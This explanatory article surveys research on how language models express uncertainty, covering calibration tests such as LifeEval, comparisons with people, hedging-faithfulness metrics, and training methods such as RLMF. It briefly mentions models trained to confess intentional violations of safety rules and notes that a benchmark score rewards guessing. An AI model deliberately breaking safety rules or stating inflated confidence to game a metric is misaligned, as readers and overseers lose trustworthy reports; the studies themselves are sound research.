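Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary a question's difficulty without changing its subject. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%.

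Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. A model that wrote "80%" every time would be overconfident on a test where it scored 50% and underconfident on one where it scored 95%.

The averages leave out some of the most interesting replies, the 54 in which models answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Michael and colleagues dropped these because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which reduced the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

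### Whether reasoning models give better percentages

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, and their percentages on LifeEval were much more accurate. Their average calibration error was 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. The reasoning models also rounded less: 61% of their numbers were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the other models.

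Some of this advantage comes from memory, since a model that remembers the life tables can recall the probability instead of estimating its own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues found strong evidence that models were using figures from the tables in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from OpenAI's o3. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of only 4 points, and just one of its 751 replies showed strong evidence of memorised figures.

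In the published results, the reasoning models had a lower average error on each of the other five question sets, but by no more than about 2 points on trivia, science and reading. Their advantage was larger on logic puzzles, mostly because they answered more of them correctly, and a model that solves 97% of the puzzles can state high confidence without being far off. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% on HaluEval, where 52% of the answers were true.

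Yona and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that also found reasoning models better at expressing their confidence, one of them titled *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Reasoning probably improves the percentages, but not reliably enough for a user to trust a number just because it came from a reasoning model. Writing out reasoning can't fully explain these models' advantage, because Michael and colleagues instructed all 11 models to reason before answering, except on HaluEval.

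The same instruction spoiled the planned comparison with token probabilities, because these are close to 100% once an answer appears in the reasoning. In the three models where a comparison was possible, stated percentages were usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

### People and chatbots, before and after a task

Michael and colleagues relied only on earlier research to compare models with people. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave models and people the same tasks in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). In three of their five studies, participants predicted their score before the task and estimated it again afterwards, without learning which answers were right.

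One task was to identify 20 quick sketches. ChatGPT predicted it would get 13.2 right, got 12.5, and afterwards estimated it had got 16.1. Google's Gemini predicted 10.0, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated 14.4. People predicted 13.1, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9.

The other two tasks were quizzes with two possible answers to each question. One had 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up. The other had 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, whose answers were not available online. In each quiz, 110 people took part, and each chatbot took it 100 times.

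| Participant | Trivia: predicted | Trivia: score | Trivia: estimated afterwards | University: predicted | University: score | University: estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
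| Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Claude Haiku's estimates improved significantly afterwards in both quizzes, and Claude Sonnet's improved in the trivia quiz. People's estimates did not improve in the trivia quiz, where their average guess afterwards was worse than they would have expected from tossing a coin. Gemini became more overconfident after every task, and ChatGPT after two of the three. Bittel simplifies these results in the university's news summary, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by writing that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

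Across the five studies, the chatbots' estimates of their total scores were closer than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equal in four and worse in seven. This count partly reflects how much people differ. In the trivia quiz, people's average prediction was almost exactly right, while ChatGPT's was more than 3 questions too high. Yet the typical person was wrong by 3.5 questions and the typical ChatGPT run by 3.4. Some people guessed far too high and others far too low, so their errors cancelled out in the average. ChatGPT's errors varied in size, but its predictions were nearly always too high. Errors in a consistent direction are easier to correct for. But 100 runs of one chatbot are much weaker evidence than 100 independent people.

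Participants also stated a confidence for each question, and everyone did badly on the two quizzes. In the trivia quiz, the AUROC was 0.50 for people, which is no better than chance, and 0.65 for the best chatbot, Claude Sonnet. In the university quiz, it was between 0.52 and 0.58 for everyone. Confidence tracked accuracy better in sketch recognition, where the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

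ChatGPT and Gemini were often more overconfident after a task than before it, so asking for their confidence first may help. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a method called answer-free confidence estimation. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, before asking for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

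The table compares the method with a standard prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence together. It gives average calibration errors in percentage points, calculated from the results for each subject and level.

| Model | High school and college biology | Expert questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 → 5 | 37 → 16 | 23 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 → 14 | 49 → 16 | 33 → 14 |
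| Llama 3 70B | 2 → 14 | 43 → 17 | 27 → 15 |

The error fell by more than half on expert questions but rose on the easiest ones. Asking first mostly lowered confidence, which helps when confidence was too high. The models answered about 90% of the high school and college biology questions correctly, so their usual high confidence was appropriate there. GPT-4o's estimates also followed difficulty more closely than before. The paper lists a 58.4% reduction in average error for GPT-4o, but the individual results show that this is Claude's figure and that GPT-4o's was 43%.

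The standard prompt asks about one question at a time and the new method asks about ten, so part of the difference could come from the grouping. A fairer comparison is with another prompt Xu and colleagues tried, which had the model answer ten questions and estimate its score in the same reply. GPT-4o's average error with that prompt was 18 points, so separating the estimate from the answers accounts for about half of its improvement. For Claude and Llama, the separation accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

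A more basic limit is that the method gives only one number for ten answers. An estimate that six are correct may be well calibrated, but the reader can't tell from it which four to check.

Xu and colleagues also found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

### Why calibration is not enough

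Perfectly calibrated percentages may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published values of AUROC, which measures this separation, and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The best value for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68–0.72 when it wrote biographies.

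Their simulation of 25,000 answers, in which a model had to discard 52% of its right answers, shows what such values cost. For every 1,000 questions, the simulated model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Withholds its least confident answers | 360 | 50 | 590 |

The 5% target measures errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Of the 410 answers it still gives, 50 are wrong, which is 12%. With the same score distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding more than 95% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the published range, meeting the original target would still mean withholding about 28% of them.

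Yona and colleagues simulated this result rather than measuring it. They drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, which they chose to resemble those of a real model. The result shows what is lost when the scores overlap that much. They call it a conjecture that models may never be able to separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

Work on training models to confess their misbehaviour provides some evidence of a limit on how well models can recognise their own errors. The models learned to report intentional violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations, possibly because a model has no internal record of those errors. The limit may be higher than this suggests, since GPT-4o's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 in the multiple-choice test by Kumaran and colleagues. Better probes of internal states might also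 find information that current methods miss, although Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal of truth covers all rare facts.

Two confidence signals with the same AUROC can differ in how well they rank the most confident answers, so the AUROC doesn't fully determine how many right answers are lost when a model declines to answer in order to reduce errors. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers kept against errors remaining. With the curve, researchers can tell whether a method keeps more right answers at the same error rate or only moves the model along its existing curve by making it decline more often.

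### The same trade-off on real questions

For evidence from actual models, Yona and colleagues used *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA that reduces its 4,326 questions to 1,000. A typical question is which university gave the biologist David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. The original contained wrong answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed these, balanced the topics and allowed a range for numerical answers. Where they had a choice, they kept questions that leading models had failed, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

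Most leading models in the 2025 results answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined many questions and gave fewer right answers. No model both answered most questions and made few errors, as one would expect if models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

Newer models may be moving towards that combination. In the October 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers was 9 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but its share of wrong answers was 17 points lower, a much better trade-off than the one in the simulation. Of the questions Gemini got either right or wrong, it got about 92% right. But these are different models on a different test, and nobody outside Google knows how many right answers Gemini 4 Carbon withheld.

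The main score on SimpleQA Verified partly conceals this trade-off. It is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. If $c$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, the score simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1 + a}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the original study, 55.6 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5. Under the formula, one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore raise its expected score by making any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right.

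The score can change very little even when a model makes many more errors. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers more than tripled when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess if unsure. By this formula, its score would have fallen only from 23.4 to 22.0.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten replies about the lighthouse had wrongly named Paul Oster, agreement would still be 100% and the semantic entropy zero, the same as for ten correct replies. More samples wouldn't reveal the error, because the method measures only whether answers differ.

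Simhi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found errors of this kind even on questions that a model could consistently answer correctly. A seemingly trivial change to the prompt led the model to give a wrong answer with high certainty. This happened in different models and on different sets of questions, and existing methods for reducing hallucinations worked less well on these errors than on others. The researchers looked specifically for such cases, so their results don't show how common these errors are in ordinary use.

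The finding complicates Yona and colleagues' view that only more knowledge can fix a confident mistake. In these cases the model already had the knowledge, much as in the prompt pairs Ruscio and Thompson studied, where a model answered the same question correctly or incorrectly depending on the labels around it.

It also suggests asking the question in a different setting to see whether the answer changes, a check that repeated sampling can't provide. This check can still miss errors. In the medical test by Kim and colleagues, models often kept the same wrong answer when the patient's age changed by a few days. And if one prompt consistently yields Ida Renn and another consistently yields Paul Oster, the user knows something is wrong but still needs another source to find out who designed the lighthouse.

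## Doubt expressed in words, and how readers take it

When someone asks a chatbot who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery, they normally see one sentence, such as "It was Ida Renn" or "It may have been Ida Renn", rather than a percentage or ten repeated answers. They use that wording to decide whether to check the answer. Researchers can compare the wording with how strongly the model favours the answer, or with whether the answer is true. Most of the recent studies of hedging below make the first comparison.

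### Putting a number on wording

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give a claim from its wording alone, so measuring it requires readers' judgments. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had 14 people rate how assertive 800 texts sounded, including newspaper comments, online arguments and scientific writing, and then trained models to predict the ratings. Individual raters' scores correlated with the group average at about 0.7, so people broadly agreed but often differed over a particular text. How assertive people found a model's explanations correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty.

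Later studies have a language model score the wording directly. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for short texts with averaged human ratings and found a correlation of 0.88. Such a score estimates fairly well how a typical reader takes a sentence, but it is less accurate for any one reader.

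Faithfulness compares decisiveness with intrinsic confidence, which comes from repeated sampling. For a reply that makes $n$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$, Yona and colleagues define it as one minus the average gap:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

Suppose a user asks a model when a small theatre opened. If the model is asked the same question ten times, and six answers agree on 1961 while four contradict it, its intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.6. Three possible replies would score as follows, using invented but plausible figures for decisiveness.

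| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1961." | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| "I think it was 1961." | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "I really don't know, perhaps 1961." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Too much doubt lowers the score just as too little does. The year the theatre really opened plays no part in the calculation.

Averaging faithfulness over many answers can give a high score to a model that always sounds sure. Suppose a model states 100 answers with complete assurance, but its intrinsic confidence is 1 for 80 of them and 0.2 for the other 20. Its average faithfulness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. The cMFG score (conditional mean faithful generation) therefore groups answers by intrinsic confidence, averages faithfulness within each group, and gives every group equal weight. In this example, the score is (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.6.

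A model that sounds completely sure at every level of confidence from 0 to 1 gets a cMFG of 0.5. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence, and put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. But other wording that never varies can score higher. If a model made every claim sound 50% likely, its decisiveness would always be 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would average 0.25, and its cMFG would be 0.75. It would score better than the leading models, although readers would learn nothing from its hedges. A cMFG score therefore needs an accompanying plot that shows whether the wording changes with confidence.

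### Where current models stand

Newer studies use an adjusted score, $\text{cMFG}^*$, which averages only over the range of confidence that a model shows. This avoids groups with almost no answers, but a model can then score well by having high confidence in every answer and expressing little doubt. On competition mathematics, Gani and colleagues measured a small Qwen2.5 model's average confidence at 0.94, its decisiveness at 0.97 and its adjusted score at 0.91.

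The strongest models do only moderately well, even with a prompt designed to make their hedges more faithful. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them with such a prompt on ten sets of questions and reported average adjusted scores of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5.

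These scores depend on how people understand hedges. A model might use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.8, which would mislead a new reader but not one who had learned the habit. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such habits in 13 models across 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average would be 0.7.

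On new questions from the same set, the value assigned to a phrase differed from the model's actual confidence by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On questions from a different set, the average gap was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26 points, so a reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's trivia answers could badly misjudge it in science answers.

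The phrases also had similar values. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the values by their mean and got ratios from 0.08 to 0.29, with 0.17 for Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-32B's phrases averaged 0.75, the standard deviation would be 0.13, and most phrases would stand for a confidence between about 0.62 and 0.88. Liu and Cohan reject the explanation that the models' confidence varied too little, because it usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. That range doesn't fully rule out the explanation, since a few uncertain answers can produce a wide range even if nearly all the others are close to 1.

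Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but the ranking counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When that entry was removed, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a reply hedges at all, but usually much less from whether it says "probably" or "possibly".

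Part of the problem is how models put likelihood into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this without requiring models to assess their own confidence. It gave nine models simulated forecasts, for example of a flood or a cancer, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities. The models had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and also describe how certain the forecast was.

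The models usually repeated the same phrase when given the same prompt, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. A model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did worse at describing the certainty of a forecast than the likelihood of the event. The problem remained when the models were given the summary figures and did not have to work them out. However, six of the nine models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The scoring also penalised a model for never using some of the phrases, though a sensible writer might leave some out too.

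### Hesitation in written reasoning

Many products now show users some of a model's reasoning, and Gani and colleagues note that people take long reasoning as a sign of deliberation and competence. They scored the wording of each step in the reasoning of seven models on mathematics, science, law and puzzle-like stories. Repeating a whole chain of reasoning produces different steps each time, so to measure confidence in a step, they generated ten continuations from the start of that step and counted how many were consistent with the original. They also used two confidence measures based on the model's internal calculations.

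An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had average adjusted scores of 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the confidence measure, and QwQ-32B had 0.67 to 0.76. Both could sound fairly sure even when they did badly. The DeepSeek model answered only 6% of the questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68.

The researchers compared two ordinary models with versions of the same models trained further on long examples of reasoning. The table gives results on graduate-level science questions before and after that training, with confidence calculated from token probabilities and internal states.

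| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Adjusted cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

The trained versions' outputs contained far more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction, but their measured confidence did not fall. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution a faithful sign of their confidence. However, a phrase such as "Wait, let me check that" may be a step in the work rather than a report of doubt. The comparison also left out the measure based on repeated continuations, which can give very different results. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a confidence measure based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with the one based on repeated continuations.

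This result is compatible with the evidence that reasoning models state more accurate percentages. A model can give a sensible percentage at the end of its reasoning even if the wording of that reasoning doesn't reliably show how confident it was along the way.

### What readers do with a plain statement

Readers seem to treat a reply without a hedge as a claim of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each person saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

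| Marvin's wording | Example | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | "I'm certain it's…" | Relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time |
| Plain | "The answer is…" | Relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | Looked it up about 90% of the time |

The participants could not see the proposed capital and probably didn't know the right one, so they had little but the wording to judge by. Readers who know something about a subject have other reasons to doubt an answer. The result still matters because plain wording was the models' default. Zhou and colleagues also put multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models in 2023, and only 5% of the answers to an ordinary prompt expressed any certainty or doubt.

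When the prompt asked the models to say how sure they were, they did so more often, but six of the nine used assured wording significantly more often than hedges. Assured answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Hedges were therefore of some use in spotting wrong answers, but a reader who trusted every assured answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether people learn how far to trust the wording. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds, with feedback after each one. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so players could finish with a positive score only by using the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones. One group always saw right answers worded confidently and wrong ones hedged. Another group saw five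 confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds.

The second group scored lower, and its scores stayed lower in the last 30 rounds, even though the wording was accurate again. A third group, which saw hedges on five right answers, also scored lower in the early rounds. The groups were small and the game was about capitals, but the results suggest that a few confident errors can make people worse at using accurate hedges later.

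### Training a model to hedge

Using example replies to teach a model to hedge leads to what Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. Base models learn from text that seldom expresses doubt, so developers have to show them how to hedge. But the right amount of doubt depends on the model and changes as the model learns. If an example attaches "I'm not sure" to a fact the model gives consistently, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have.

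A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its wording would look faithful on most tests, because models are usually unsure about rare names, but it would also hedge about the rare names it knows.

Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of remedy. MetaFaith, from 2025, is a prompting method that can include telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, also from 2025, trains a model on replies that express doubt through simple sentence templates. The third method, their own, is reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and in RLMF the model must also predict how faithful its stated confidence is.

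In RLMF, the model gives every sentence a confidence score. The training program generates several replies to each question, estimates intrinsic confidence from how well they agree, and rewards scores that come close to it. It gives smaller roles to other rewards, including one for right answers. The model then predicts what share of its scores were close enough. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual share, the quality of the prediction is

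$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a reply is more faithful than the average for its question, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. Suppose a reply has five sentences and four of the scores are close enough, so the actual share is 0.8. A prediction of 0.7 gives a $Z$ of 0.99 and a multiplier of 1.99, while a prediction of 0.1 gives 0.51 and 1.51. Training therefore reinforces the reply more strongly when the prediction is 0.7. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so an accurate prediction can't make up for bad scores.

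Finally, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the reply by replacing each number with a suitable hedge from a prepared list, adapted to the audience. The table shows average adjusted scores and accuracy across the ten sets of questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: adjusted cMFG | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Qwen3-8B: adjusted cMFG | Qwen3-8B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
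| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, confidence in numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, confidence in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The prompt improved faithfulness a little but lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Its benefit may be even smaller than it appears in the table. When Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, the values of the hedging phrases moved closer together, which makes the phrases harder to tell apart. Gani and colleagues found that such prompts raised reasoning models' accuracy but left their faithfulness almost unchanged.

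RLMF clearly did best, scoring above the 0.75 that uniform hedging could get on the original cMFG. More importantly, Liu and colleagues found that RLMF worked about equally well at every level of intrinsic confidence, which uniform hedging would not. The untrained models and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did poorly when confidence was low, which is when a hedge is most useful. Human judges preferred RLMF's wording to Faithful Uncertainty Tuning's in 95–98% of comparisons, partly because the older method kept repeating the same phrases.

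The advertised gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning is Qwen's rise from 0.51 to 0.83, and ordinary reinforcement learning had left Qwen slightly worse than no training. Llama gained only 9%. The multiplier also gives faithfulness more weight whatever the model predicts about itself, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the predictions.

RLMF also has drawbacks. It left Llama's intrinsic confidence less well matched to its accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning did, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20, although both were better than the original 0.33. The method was also sensitive to the choice of training questions. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 questions, half from those where the model rated its own wording most faithful and half from those where it rated it least faithful. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen's accuracy fell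 from 55% to 23%. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 and the Gemini models were less faithful but answered many more questions correctly.

### Faithful to the model or to the facts

Even with perfect faithfulness, models would still make some confident errors, such as model B's "It opened in 1913" in the Harrow Ferry example. The Marvin experiment suggests that most readers would rely on that reply. The alternative goal is to match the wording to the chance that the answer is true.

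Yona and colleagues' best argument for faithfulness is that it requires only information inside the model. To hedge faithfully, a model has to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and choose words to match, whether or not 0.6 is the right confidence to have. Matching words to the truth requires a way to detect errors that the model repeats consistently, and current signals separate right answers from wrong ones too poorly for that.

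Yona and colleagues also argue that faithful hedges give readers information they would lose if the model declined to answer. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it declines to answer, the reader loses those 60. If it states all 100 flatly, it makes 40 confident errors. If it adds "I think" to each, the reader gets the 60 right answers and a warning that any of the 100 may be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to the way patients trust a doctor for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything.

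That example assumes that intrinsic confidence matches accuracy, but post-training often breaks this match. If post-training makes a model give the same answer almost every time, the faithful wording becomes "It was 1961", even though the model is no more accurate than before. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can damage the confidence signal and call for methods that preserve it.

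The case for aiming at the truth is that readers care about the theatre, not about whether the model would repeat itself. Developers can also correct confidence that is too high on average. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with the wording of five open models. They took three sets of questions and used 30% of each to learn how often answers at a given level of confidence were right. On the remaining questions, they corrected the confidence, looked up hedges that convey the corrected level, and had a language model rewrite the answer. (They use "faithfulness" for how well the wording fits the true outcome, which is almost the opposite of Yona and colleagues' meaning.)

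When confidence was based on 20 repeated answers, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45–59%. The reduction was 30–62% when the correction came from a different set of questions. Three small language models stood in for human readers, and generating 20 answers to every question takes a lot of computation. But the results show that the confidence a model expresses can match how often it is right much more closely, without the model gaining any new knowledge.

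This correction treats all answers with the same initial confidence alike. If answers given at 0.9 confidence are right 60% of the time, it adds a hedge such as "probably" to all of them. This improves on false assurance and also covers errors that the model repeats, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the extreme case, it puts "probably" before every claim, which is like giving every answer 60% confidence. Yona and colleagues object that such uniform hedging gives the reader no information, but the coin-toss example shows that a faithfulness score can also reward it.

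Supporters of the more ambitious goal can reply that better methods may still find a signal of truth inside the model. They have in mind evidence such as the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW".

One training procedure can serve both goals. Liu and colleagues rewarded faithfulness first but also gave some reward for matching the truth. Faithfulness seems the more sensible minimum, because when a model is asked the same question ten times and gives dates spread over ten years, stating one of them flatly hides the evidence of doubt. But users would then need to understand that "I'm confident" means roughly "I would give the same answer again".

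Because readers already take plain statements as certain, a model can mark only the doubtful date or line of code and leave the rest of the reply plain, as Yona and colleagues suggest. This addresses the common practical objection that people dislike constant hedging. The hedge can also give the reason for the doubt, so the reader knows whether to clarify the question ("It depends whether you mean the first performance or the official opening") or check another source ("I don't recall the year").

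When a model can search the web, low confidence can also trigger a search before the model answers. The theatre's date would be a good candidate, since four of ten answers disagreed. If a model always answers 1913 for the bridge, this method would not trigger a search.
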